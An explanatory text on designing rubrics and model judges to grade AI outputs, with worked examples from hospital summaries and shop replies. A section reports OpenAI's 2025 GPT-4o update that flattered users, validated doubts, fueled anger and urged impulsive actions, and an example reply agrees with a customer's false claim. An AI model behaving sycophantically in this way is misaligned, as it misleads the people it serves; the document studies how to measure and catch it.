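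Judges should give evidence for each verdict, preferably by quoting the passage that meets or breaks the criterion. It may be better to ask a model judge for the verdict before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared this order with the reverse and with giving no explanation, and putting the verdict first produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge that explains first may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict. But putting the verdict first also made judges more likely to call a criterion met, which means more false passes. An explanation does not prove how the model reached its verdict, so a reviewer should check the quoted passage against the reply.

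Sometimes the evidence isn't there. Suppose the reply to the parent links to a web page listing the warning signs, and the judge can't open the link. *Autorubric* lets the judge answer "cannot assess" instead of guessing. The team then has to decide what that verdict is worth. If the reply meets the other two positive criteria and doesn't mention aspirin, the choice changes its score considerably:

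| Treatment of the unassessed criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave it out of the calculation | 13/13 = 1.00 |
| Give half credit | 15.5/18 = 0.86 |
| Give no credit | 13/18 = 0.72 |

Leaving a criterion out of the score is reasonable when a fault in the test, such as a missing document, makes it impossible to judge. It is risky when the reply itself is the reason the criterion can't be judged, because a vague reply could then get a perfect score.

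Graded examples can also help judges agree. In *Autorubric*'s test on college chemistry answers, a model judge's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% when it saw five examples with the correct verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. In the chatbot test, examples made little difference to one model and slightly lowered the accuracy of another. The choice of model mattered far more in that test. The best model matched 60.4% of the reference verdicts and the worst matched 19.4%.

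### Testing the rubric on real outputs

A criterion can be clear and still be wrong for the task. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented request to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. A rubric might have three criteria: the Q3 sheet has a column labeled Total, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed.

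Applying the rubric to three attempts reveals two gaps that are easy to miss when reading it. The first attempt fills the column with formulas. The second pastes in the same numbers as fixed values, so the totals will be wrong as soon as anyone edits a monthly figure. Both get full marks. The third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and the judge has to guess whether the restyling counts as a change.

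Hasanbeig and colleagues distinguish four defects in rubrics:

- **Unfair:** a criterion fails outputs that do what the task asked. Requiring the totals to be in column E, for instance, would fail a correct sheet that has them in column F.
- **Incomplete:** outputs differ in a way that matters, but no criterion covers it, as with the formulas and the pasted numbers.
- **Non-discriminating:** every output gets the same verdict, so the criterion says nothing about which is better.
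- **Uncheckable:** the evidence can't settle the verdict, as with the restyled heading.

Their software finds these defects by collecting several attempts at the same task, ideally from different models, and having a model judge grade each attempt on each criterion. Another model looks for suspicious patterns, such as a criterion that good attempts keep failing, and a third repairs the rubric. A criterion that every attempt meets may still belong in a pass-fail rubric. If no chatbot in the test suggests aspirin, the criterion about aspirin doesn't help rank them, but the hospital would still want it in the rubric when testing the next version.

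They tested the resulting rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using outputs from three recent models. For comparison, a model wrote a second set of rubrics from only the task and the original workbook, and the same model judge applied both sets. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched a reference solution. The RubricCraft rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, while the comparison rubrics passed 42.6%. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, the RubricCraft rubrics failed none and the comparison rubrics failed 2.6%.

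This improvement probably came from giving the rubric writer better information and instructions at the start. The model that wrote the RubricCraft rubrics had more detailed instructions than the writer of the comparison rubrics, and only it could see what the reference solution changed in the workbook. Repairing the rubrics after looking at one attempt made no difference to the grading. The false-pass rate is still high, at 29.5%.

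Comparing attempts from three different models revealed further defects and led to repairs on 20 tasks whose rubrics had seemed fine when the software checked only one attempt. AI agents reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. When answers from several different models conflict with the reference, it is therefore worth checking the reference before assuming the answers are wrong.

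Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, since some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. A person who knows the task should settle such cases before the team uses the reference to measure anyone's error rate.

### Can a list of criteria miss overall quality?

A reply to the parent could meet every positive criterion and still be bad. For example, it might leave the advice to get care today until the eleventh paragraph, after a long digression. Critics of rubrics argue that quality often depends on how the parts fit together, which a list of separate checks can't capture.

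The research organization RAND has some evidence for this. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work:

- **Single rubric:** the model reads the experts' whole rubric and gives one score.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- **List of items:** the model checks each item on the experts' list separately, and the score is the number of items met.
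- **Model-written subcriteria:** a model splits the experts' rubric into smaller weighted criteria.
- **Optimized prompt:** software repeatedly revises the instructions to reduce errors on examples that a model wrote.

They used 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had already graded all of them. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, was:

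| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.4% |
| Model-written subcriteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | not tested |
| Optimized prompt | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on all three. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. They report that it reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with simpler baseline models using the same kind of rubric, not compared with the other four methods. On the essays, GPT-4.1 also came closer to the experts than three administrative assistants did, though that is a very small comparison group. Newer models have replaced all five in the experiment and may handle long or complicated rubrics better.

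The results count against splitting up an expert's rubric automatically, but they are weaker evidence against lists that experts write. The experts had given each essay one overall score, so a method that also gives one overall score had an advantage. A model generated the subcriteria, and software set their weights using artificial examples. The biology answers are a fairer test because experts wrote the items. On those answers, checking the items separately gave lower errors than the single rubric for the three smaller models and higher errors for the two larger ones, but the differences could be due to chance.

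A list of criteria can also fail good answers. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write replies to 285 of their cases, and other physicians graded them. On average the replies met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have given poor answers, but they may also have left out points that a sensible colleague would consider unnecessary. Physicians' low score on HealthBench Professional could have a similar explanation. A long list favors replies that mention everything, even when a busy reader might prefer a more selective one.

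On the other hand, an overall grade doesn't show what to fix. *Autorubric* describes an experiment in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote reviews of ten scientific papers. With one line of instructions, the reviews scored 0.47 on a list of ten criteria. Another model revised the instructions after seeing which criteria the reviews had failed, and the score rose to 0.85, about the same as with instructions written by an expert.

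A team can get the benefits of both methods by asking judges for an overall grade as well as a verdict on each criterion, then reading the outputs where the two disagree. The reply with the buried advice would score 1.0 on the doctor's rubric, but a judge might give it 2 out of 5 overall. The doctor could then add a criterion requiring the advice to get care today to appear in the first two sentences.

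## Summaries and tone: two worked rubrics

Parents of a feverish two-month-old all need much the same advice, so one doctor could write the criteria for a good reply. Criteria for a summary are harder to write because what it must contain depends on who will read it. Tone is also harder because a reply can be too cold or too flattering.

### Unsupported statements and omissions

A summary can contain a statement its source does not support or omit something its reader needs. Anyone with both texts can find an unsupported statement. Finding an omission also requires knowing the reader's purpose, since every summary leaves out most of its source.

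To look for unsupported statements, a judge can take three steps:

1. Split the summary into separate claims. "Maintenance will repair the call bell on Friday" makes two claims, one about the repair and one about the day.
2. Look for the passage in the source that supports each claim.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source.

The requirement should say how to treat claims that are true but absent from the source. Suppose the summary of a hospital ward meeting adds that high potassium can disturb the heartbeat. This is correct, but nobody said it at the meeting, and readers may assume that a doctor there raised it as a concern. The simplest rule is to fail every such addition, because the judge can then check the summary against the source without medical knowledge.

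To look for omissions, someone first lists what the reader has to decide or do, and then the facts each decision requires. A fact belongs on the list if leaving it out could change what the reader does.

Deleting a few words can also create an unsupported statement. For example, a nurse might say that Mrs. Lee can go home tomorrow if her daughter can collect her. If the summary reads "Mrs. Lee will go home tomorrow", it makes a claim that nobody at the meeting made. The overgeneralized conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in summaries of research are errors of this kind. It is better to grade such errors as unsupported statements than as omissions, because the judge can then fail them without deciding whether the reader needed the missing words.

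### One omission, two verdicts

Suppose the ward's staff meet at 5 p.m. and establish five things:

- The ward needs one more nurse on Saturday.
- Maintenance will repair the call bell by bed 12 on Friday.
- Mrs. Lee can go home tomorrow if her daughter can collect her.
- Mr. Shaw's potassium is too high, so the doctor has stopped his blood pressure tablet.
- The laboratory will report Mr. Shaw's repeat potassium test at 9 p.m., and the night doctor must check it.

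A model writes two summaries of the meeting.

*Summary A:* "The ward needs one more nurse on Saturday. Maintenance will repair the call bell by bed 12 on Friday. Mrs. Lee can go home tomorrow if her daughter can collect her. The doctor has stopped Mr. Shaw's blood pressure tablet because his potassium is too high."

*Summary B:* "The ward needs one more nurse on Saturday. Mrs. Lee will go home tomorrow. The doctor has stopped Mr. Shaw's blood pressure tablet because his potassium is too high. The night doctor must check his repeat test at 9 p.m."

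The hospital could use either text as meeting notes for the ward manager, who arranges staff, repairs and beds, or as a handover for the night doctor, who takes over the patients. The rubric marks which criteria apply to each use:

| Criterion | Applies to | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports every claim | Both | Met | Not met: Mrs. Lee's return home was conditional |
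| Gives the need for a nurse on Saturday | Notes | Met | Met |
| Gives the day of the repair | Notes | Met | Not met |
| Says that Mrs. Lee may leave tomorrow, and on what condition | Notes | Met | Not met |
| Says that Mr. Shaw's tablet has stopped, and why | Handover | Met | Met |
| Tells the night doctor to check the 9 p.m. result | Handover | Not met | Met |

If a summary must meet every criterion that applies to it, summary A passes as meeting notes and fails as a handover. The verdicts differ only because the summary leaves out the 9 p.m. test. The manager doesn't need to know about the test, but without that information the night doctor might never look at the result, and Mr. Shaw could get worse for hours before anyone noticed.

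Summary B fails both times because its claim about Mrs. Lee is unsupported whoever reads it. But how serious that error is depends on the reader. A manager might give Mrs. Lee's bed to someone else, while the night doctor would probably do nothing differently. A hospital could reasonably prefer B to A as a handover, even though both fail. It should also hesitate before making every unsupported claim a gate.

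A judge who receives only the transcript and the summary has to guess who the reader is. If one judge imagines the manager and another imagines the night doctor, their verdicts on summary A will conflict even if both grade carefully, and adding more judges would not help. The instructions to both the judge and the model that writes the summary should specify the reader and what that reader will do next.

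### Error rates and the judges that find errors

An error rate for summaries is meaningless without its unit. Suppose 1% of a system's claims are unsupported and each summary makes 12 claims. If the errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%.

The same system's error rate could therefore be advertised as 1% or 11%. If errors cluster in a few difficult summaries, fewer than 11% of summaries will be affected.

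Peters and Chin-Yee's rates of 26 to 73% are the shares of summaries that contained overgeneralized conclusions, so they can't be compared with a rate per claim or with a rate that includes omissions. Human writers scored higher than newer models on faithfulness in the ratings by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, but a hospital can't get its expected failure rate from an average rating out of 5, because the average doesn't show how many summaries contained an error.

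Model judges have largely replaced word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, but how well they work depends heavily on the material. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models apply human-written rubrics to four collections of text that people had already scored. The models' scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and for helpful replies to requests, about 0.5 for summaries of news articles, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The models judged clarity and engagement much as people did, but did worse on criteria that depended on facts.

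One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, scored the biomedical summaries inconsistently. Siro and colleagues compared its scores with and without graded examples in the instructions, and the two sets agreed 86% of the time for conversations but only 32% for the biomedical summaries. Newer models have replaced all five judges and may well do better. The results are still a good reason to test a judge on the hospital's own material, because one that works well on customer replies may be poor at checking medical summaries.

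A correlation also doesn't show how many errors a judge misses. The hospital could measure this by planting errors in summaries that two nurses have confirmed as correct. It would change one fact in some summaries, delete a required fact from others, and count how many of these errors the judge finds. Some should be subtle, such as a missing "if", because a judge that notices "9 a.m." in place of "9 p.m." may still overlook a lost condition.

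Even a good judge will raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. The judge flags 16 of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29. Only 36% of the 45 flagged claims are real errors, so a flag should not fail a summary automatically. A nurse can check the 45 flagged claims much faster than all 1,000, but will miss the four errors the judge didn't flag.

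### Tone needs two limits

More completeness is better up to the length limit, but tone can be too warm as well as too cold. Suppose the shop's customers rate replies from 1 (not warm) to 5 (very warm), and the shop requires an average of at least 4. Cold replies fail, but a gushing reply passes with a 5.

A better scale puts the right tone at the midpoint, for example from −3 (much too cold) through 0 (right) to +3 (much too flattering), with tolerance limits at −1 and +1. The shop should then calculate the share of replies within those limits, since an average can hide failures at both ends. If one reply scores −2 and another +3, their average of +0.5 is within the limits although both replies fail.

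Suppose a mother complains to a shop that her daughter's present was due on Monday but came on Thursday, after the birthday. She says she paid for express delivery. The shop's records confirm the delay but list the order as standard delivery, and its policy is to refund the delivery fee for a late parcel. Here are two possible replies.

*Reply A:* "Your parcel arrived three days late. We have refunded the $6 delivery fee. Our records show standard delivery, not express."

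*Reply B:* "You are clearly a wonderful parent, and we are so very sorry! You paid for express delivery, and you have every right to be furious. We have refunded the $6 delivery fee."

| Criterion | Limit | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologizes for the delay | Too cold | No | Yes |
| Mentions the missed birthday | Too cold | No | No |
| Praises the customer's character | Too flattering | No | Yes |
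| Agrees with a claim that the records contradict | Too flattering | No | Yes: express delivery |
| Encourages the customer's anger | Too flattering | No | Yes |

The shop might call a reply too cold if it does neither of the first two things, and too flattering if it does any of the last three. By these criteria, reply A is too cold and reply B is too flattering.

The rubric has an advantage over the single scale because a reply can fail in both directions at once. "You are clearly a wonderful parent. Fee refunded." contains praise but no apology and no mention of the birthday. A judge limited to one number might give it a 0, which would pass it. A reply can also be both warm and honest. It could apologize for missing the birthday, then explain that the order had standard delivery but should still have come on Monday. That reply would be warmer than reply A and correct the customer just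 as clearly.

Separate yes-or-no questions also avoid a weakness in model judges' numerical ratings. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their own most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50% of the time. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, two of the models gave even the worse reply in each pair an average between 7 and 8. These ratings were of overall quality, so models may use a scale centered on 0 differently. Still, a shop that asked such a judge to rate tone from 1 to 10 would probably get high scores for both reply A and reply B.

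If the shop needs a number, it can make it steadier by using the probability that the model assigns to each possible rating instead of the one rating it happens to write:

rating = Σ k × p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of rating k. If the judge assigns 60% to +1 and 40% to +2, the result is +1.4, which is always above the upper limit. A single sampled rating would pass the same reply six times in ten. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether the judge scored the better of two replies higher, and found that methods of this sort matched or beat ordinary ratings, with average accuracy up to five percentage points higher. These methods require access to the model's probabilities.

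### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that went past the upper limit even though users' ratings had not revealed the problem. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Researchers call this eagerness to please *sycophancy*.

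OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users also tried the new model, and OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used it. They seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it, so the requirement lacked what Planguage calls a meter.

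Users' ratings could show that a model was too cold, because people dislike cold replies, but many people enjoy flattery, so the ratings could not reliably show that a model was too flattering. The mother in the example might give reply B a thumbs-up because it praises her and agrees with her about the express delivery. Only someone with the order record could tell that the reply was wrong. Asking people whether they accept an output works for a metallic ring, but for tone it sets only the lower limit, below which a reply is too cold. The judge needs to know the facts of the case to set the upper limit.

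Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users responded positively, and later called that decision wrong. It has since committed to blocking releases on such qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good.

That commitment is reasonable but hard to turn into a rule. The testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. If any tester's unease could stop a release, many harmless changes would never be released. A team could instead use the unease to look for a missing criterion. It might read 50 pairs of replies from the old and new versions and try to name the difference. If the new version agrees with customers more often when they are wrong, the team can add that to the rubric and count how often it happens.

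OpenAI also says in the statement that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. It believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testers should therefore apply the tone rubric to the finished version, even if every change has already passed on its own.

### From style rules to values

The rules OpenAI's testers had in mind come from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Earlier versions gave direct guidance on tone. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section on the default conversational style, "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and another on formatting and delivery. The main body of the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also consisted of direct instructions to the model and specific principles.

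On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. A model should be faithful to what people want, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did this because models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

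This makes sense as guidance for a model. A detailed rule such as "always apologize" produces an absurd apology to a customer who only wrote to say thank you. A model that understands what an apology is for would leave it out without needing a written exception.

Values are harder to test than format or tone. Anyone can check whether a reply has more than five bullet points. Checking whether it is warm takes a panel of raters, but they know which quality to rate. The new value of care covers attention to the circumstances of the people affected, relevant social and professional norms, and reliable work. Before a tester can apply this to reply A, someone must decide what the norms of customer service require when a birthday present is late. One shop may expect an apology and an explanation, while another may think a quick refund is the most considerate reply, and both could claim to be acting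 with care.

The change therefore shifts the job of writing precise criteria from OpenAI to the people who use its models. A shop can give the assistant a broad value in its instructions and still test the replies with the five criteria above, because a model's instructions and the test of its output can be separate documents.

The upper limit on tone is still fairly explicit. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), under the new Spec the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The shop can test this by sending the assistant the same order record with two complaints, one from a customer who insists she paid for express delivery and one from a customer who remembers choosing standard. The assistant fails if it confirms whatever each customer believes.

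In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the new version deletes "kindness" and "love humanity", which are more than matters of style. He also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The second criticism matters more for testing. Nearly every model would pass a test built from obvious examples, so a shop needs examples close to both limits, such as a reply with a curt apology and one with slightly too much sympathy.

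Mowshowitz quotes a passage about another case where, as with tone, the acceptable band has two limits. When someone wants help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it. Helping without comment could be too compliant, while refusing because the model predicts regret would be too controlling. A rubric for this case would again need separate criteria for the two failures.

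OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. So a supplier who says an assistant runs on a model with good published values has not shown how the assistant replies to this shop's customers.

### When yes and no are both reasonable

Suppose the assistant writes: "Sorry for the delay. We have refunded the $6 delivery fee." This reply passes the rubric because it contains an apology, but the apology is perfunctory. When the shop asks 100 people whether the reply is too cold, 40 say yes and 60 say no.

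As with the brisk reply, some of those people may think either answer is reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call *rating indeterminacy*. It can arise because the rater lacks context, such as how upset the customer was, or because nobody has defined how cold is too cold. The ratings don't show this indeterminacy when the question permits only one answer, and the size of the effect can be calculated.

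Let y be the share who say "too cold" when they must choose one answer. Let β be the share of the remaining raters who would also have accepted "too cold" as a reasonable answer. The share who find "too cold" reasonable is then

y + β × (1 − y).

If β is 0.3, this is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 58%. Suppose the shop rewrites any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call too cold. If it counts only the one answer each rater gave, it will send this reply, because only 40% said yes. If it counts every answer each rater considers reasonable, it will rewrite the reply, because 58% is more than half.

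The shop can't work out β from the 40 and 60, because any value from 0 to 1 fits them. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that single answers reveal what raters find reasonable only if the instructions specify what to answer when more than one option fits.

The same problem can make the wrong model judge look best. Suppose the shop compares two judges with a typical human rater on the curt apology:

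| | When forced to choose | All reasonable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Not too cold | Too cold; not too cold |
| Judge 1 | Too cold | Too cold; not too cold |
| Judge 2 | Not too cold | Not too cold |

Judge 1 has the same doubt about the reply as the human, but picks the other answer when it has to choose one. A comparison of single answers counts this as an error and favors judge 2, even though judge 2 missed the possibility that the reply is too cold.

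Guerdan and colleagues examined how often this matters, using eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks that included relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. For toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they compared single answers. When they took every reasonable answer into account, Mistral Small was the best judge. Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions about which texts to block were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

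These results depend partly on assumed values of β for the human raters. The raters had given only single answers in the original data, so the researchers could not observe which other answers they found reasonable. Instead, the researchers tried different values of β within the range they had measured for the models. The experiments show that the ranking of judges can change dramatically, but they do not measure how often people find two answers reasonable. The choice of agreement measure also mattered. With a measure that compared how often people and the judge gave each single answer, little was lost until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

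The easiest remedy is to add a third answer, such as "either answer is reasonable", with clear instructions on when to use it. For a scale with more than two options, raters can select all that apply, though this may take them longer. A team that already has thousands of single answers does not need to start again, because in the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

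When a reply is in doubt, the shop still has to decide what to do with it. Guerdan and colleagues leave this decision to whoever uses the ratings. The shop might treat "either" as too cold for a reply to an angry customer, because rewriting one reply takes little effort, but as a pass for a routine notice that a parcel has shipped.

### Noise, or different customers

Raters who each consider only one answer reasonable may still choose different answers. This disagreement has two possible interpretations, which lead to different requirements.

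On one view, the reply has a true level of coldness, and each rating is that level plus an error. Averaging more ratings reduces the error. If single ratings on the scale from −3 to +3 have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.5 for the average of four ratings and 0.1 for the average of 100. The requirement would then set limits on each reply's average rating and state how many raters to use.

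On the other view, which researchers call perspectivism, disagreement contains information about the people who disagree. Suppose 70% of the shop's customers are under 50, and 95% of them accept its usual style, but only 60% of older customers do. Overall acceptance is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%, which meets a requirement of 80%. Surveying more customers would make that figure more precise but wouldn't reveal that two in five older customers find the replies unacceptable. The shop should instead set a minimum for each group, or let customers choose between a short and a warmer style.

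OpenAI's first statement about the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is true, but it doesn't excuse the update, because a model that encourages impulsive actions is a problem even for people who like it.

The shop can find out which view fits by asking the same people to rate the same replies again a few weeks later. If many of them change their answers, the disagreement is largely noise, and the shop needs more raters or a clearer question. If they repeat their answers, averaging would hide a real difference between customers.

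The noise view usually suits the check for unsupported statements. When two nurses disagree about whether anyone said that Mrs. Lee would definitely go home, one of them has misread the transcript, and they can settle it by rereading. A dispute about an omission may need a different remedy, because the nurses could have different readers in mind. Disagreement about tone is more likely to reflect lasting differences in what people want.

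Respecting those differences does not mean giving flattery to everyone who enjoys it. The new Model Spec makes most of its rules defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin notes, but keeps firm limits where people need protection. The shop could divide its tone requirement in a similar way:

1. **Coldness.** In each age group, at least 80% of surveyed customers say that the reply they received was not too cold. Customers may choose a shorter or warmer style.
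2. **Flattery.** In a monthly check of 500 replies against the order records, no more than five agree with a claim that the records contradict. This limit is the same for every style.

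## Combining criteria and setting the pass mark

The shop set separate limits for coldness and flattery, so a warm reply can't make up for confirming a false claim. Anyone with a longer list of criteria has to decide which failures other strengths can offset and how many points an output needs to pass.

Suppose Mrs. Novak leaves hospital with methotrexate, an arthritis medicine that patients take once a week. Taking it every day can be fatal. A model summarizes her stay for her family doctor, and the hospital grades the summary with this rubric:

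| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the right dose and how often to take it | 20 |
| Names the diagnosis | 20 |
| Says when the next blood test is due | 20 |
| Explains why she needs the new medicine | 15 |
| Names the specialist to contact | 15 |
| Fits on one page | 10 |

The summary meets every criterion except the one about the dose. It says she takes 10 mg a day, when she should take 10 mg a week.

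### Three ways to combine the grades

With a weighted sum, this summary scores 80 out of 100, so it passes if the pass mark is 80. It fails if the hospital requires every criterion. It also fails if the dose is a *gate*, a criterion whose failure fails the output whatever its other grades, and the sum decides only among the summaries that get through. Two other summaries show how the rules differ:

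| Fault in the summary | Sum, pass mark 80 | Every criterion | Dose gate, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly medicine given as daily | 80, pass | Fail | Fail |
| Runs onto a second page | 90, pass | Fail | Pass |
| Omits the blood test and the specialist | 65, fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the gate followed by a sum rejects the dangerous summary and accepts the one that is slightly too long.

The hospital could try to get the same result by giving the dose more weight. When points are added up, failing one criterion is enough to fail an output only if that criterion is worth more than the gap between full marks and the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80 out of 100, the dose would need at least 21 points. At most four criteria could have 21 points each, leaving only 16 points for everything else.

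Once a correct dose is required to pass, its 20 points should be removed from the total. Every summary that meets the requirement already has those points, so a pass mark of 80 out of 100 requires only 60 of the other 80.

### What it costs to require everything

Requiring every criterion looks like the safe choice, but it makes the verdict very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that a faultless output passes all 20 criteria is

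0.98²⁰ = 66.8%.

With three gates the chance would be 94%, and with 100 required criteria it would be 13%.

The rule also gets stricter whenever someone adds a criterion, even a minor one. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested three models, since superseded, on 615 questions from business school cases. With partial credit, the models scored 88.4%, 87.2% and 81.6%. When an answer had to meet every criterion in its rubric, they passed only 49.6%, 47.6% and 32.0% of the questions. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 6.8 to 17.6 points. Patel and colleagues treat the stricter figures as a conservative lower bound, since many instructors would accept an answer that missed a point.

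In investment banking, a single missed point can matter much more. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks that junior bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. The rubrics have 150 criteria on average, each weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. Bankers reviewed every criterion weighted 10 to make sure that failing it would make the work unfit to show a client.

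The best model, GPT-5.4, met all of these critical criteria on only 2% of tasks, yet 16% of its work reached a pass mark based on the total score. Most of the work that passed on total score must therefore have failed at least one criterion the bankers considered essential.

Some of those failures may have been the judge's mistakes. The model judge agreed with bankers on 88.2% of verdicts. If it wrongly failed 11.8% of met criteria, faultless work would pass a rubric with 20 critical criteria only about 8% of the time. Replacing the judge with a banker wouldn't solve this, because two bankers agreed with each other on only 84.6% of verdicts.

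One remedy is to fail an output only when several runs of the judge all fail it. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a team that did this for an educational AI product. If mistakes were independent between runs, requiring two failures would cut the false-fail rate on each criterion from 2% to 0.04%, and a faultless output would pass all 20 criteria 99% of the time. But a model often repeats its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The rule also lets more errors through. A judge that misses 10% of wrong doses in a single run would miss up to 19% if a pass from either run were enough.

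A gate should therefore cover a failure that is serious and that judges can recognize reliably. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that at least two experts grade the same outputs, and that a measure count toward a gate only if their kappa (agreement beyond chance) is at least 0.6. If kappa is lower, the team revises the rubric.

This rule can reject a good gate when failures are rare. Suppose two doctors check the doses in 100 summaries. They agree that 97 are right and one is wrong, and each flags one more that the other accepts. They agree on 98, but kappa is only 0.49, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. The hospital should add summaries with planted dose errors before it concludes that doctors can't recognize a wrong dose.

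### The Angoff method

Nothing so far justifies a pass mark of 80. Examiners have the same problem when they set pass marks for students, and many use the Angoff method. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. As Ricker explains, each expert's pass mark is the sum of their estimates, and the final pass mark is the average across experts.

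For the hospital, the question might be: "Of 100 summaries that a family doctor could only just use safely, how many would meet this criterion?" Here are three doctors' answers for the criteria that remain after the dose gate:

| Criterion | Weight | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20 | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Next blood test | 20 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Reason for the medicine | 15 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
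| Specialist | 15 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| One page | 10 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| **Pass mark out of 80** | | **63** | **58** | **50** |

Doctor A's mark is 20 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 63. The three marks average 57. Since every weight is a multiple of five, no summary can score between 55 and 60, so a pass mark of 57 has the same effect as one of 60.

A summary scores exactly 60 if it omits only the blood test. That score passes by the panel's mark but fails by doctor A's. If the doctors are alarmed that such a summary passes, they should make the blood test a gate too.

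Ricker notes that the same method can set several marks. The hospital could repeat the exercise for an excellent summary and use the result as its Goal level.

Experts can set very different pass marks for the same exam. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, had ten faculty members rate a 120-question exam for second-year medical students. Their average pass mark was 69.1%, but individual members' pass marks ranged from 59.2% to 81.2%. A student with the average score of 74.6% would have passed under some members' marks and failed under others'.

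Five language models did the same task as the faculty and produced an average pass mark of 68.9%. After Kassab and colleagues lowered the models' and faculty's marks to allow for measurement error, each mark passed 52 of the 73 students. The models' individual marks were closer together than the faculty's, ranging from 66.2% to 72.2%, and their estimates tracked the actual difficulty of the questions somewhat better. However, the models may have agreed partly because they had similar training, and there is no correct pass mark to check either panel against.

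The models were the examiners in this experiment. Nobody seems to have published an Angoff pass mark for AI outputs. The method has a weakness there because teachers have known many borderline students, but few people have a clear idea of a borderline AI summary. A student who can explain a rare disease can usually copy a dose correctly, while a model may explain the disease well and copy the dose wrong.

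Showing the panel real outputs would help, much as Kassab and colleagues showed the faculty the students' past grades. But if the doctors only estimate how often the current model meets each criterion, the pass mark will reflect that model's current performance and may have little to do with what a family doctor needs.

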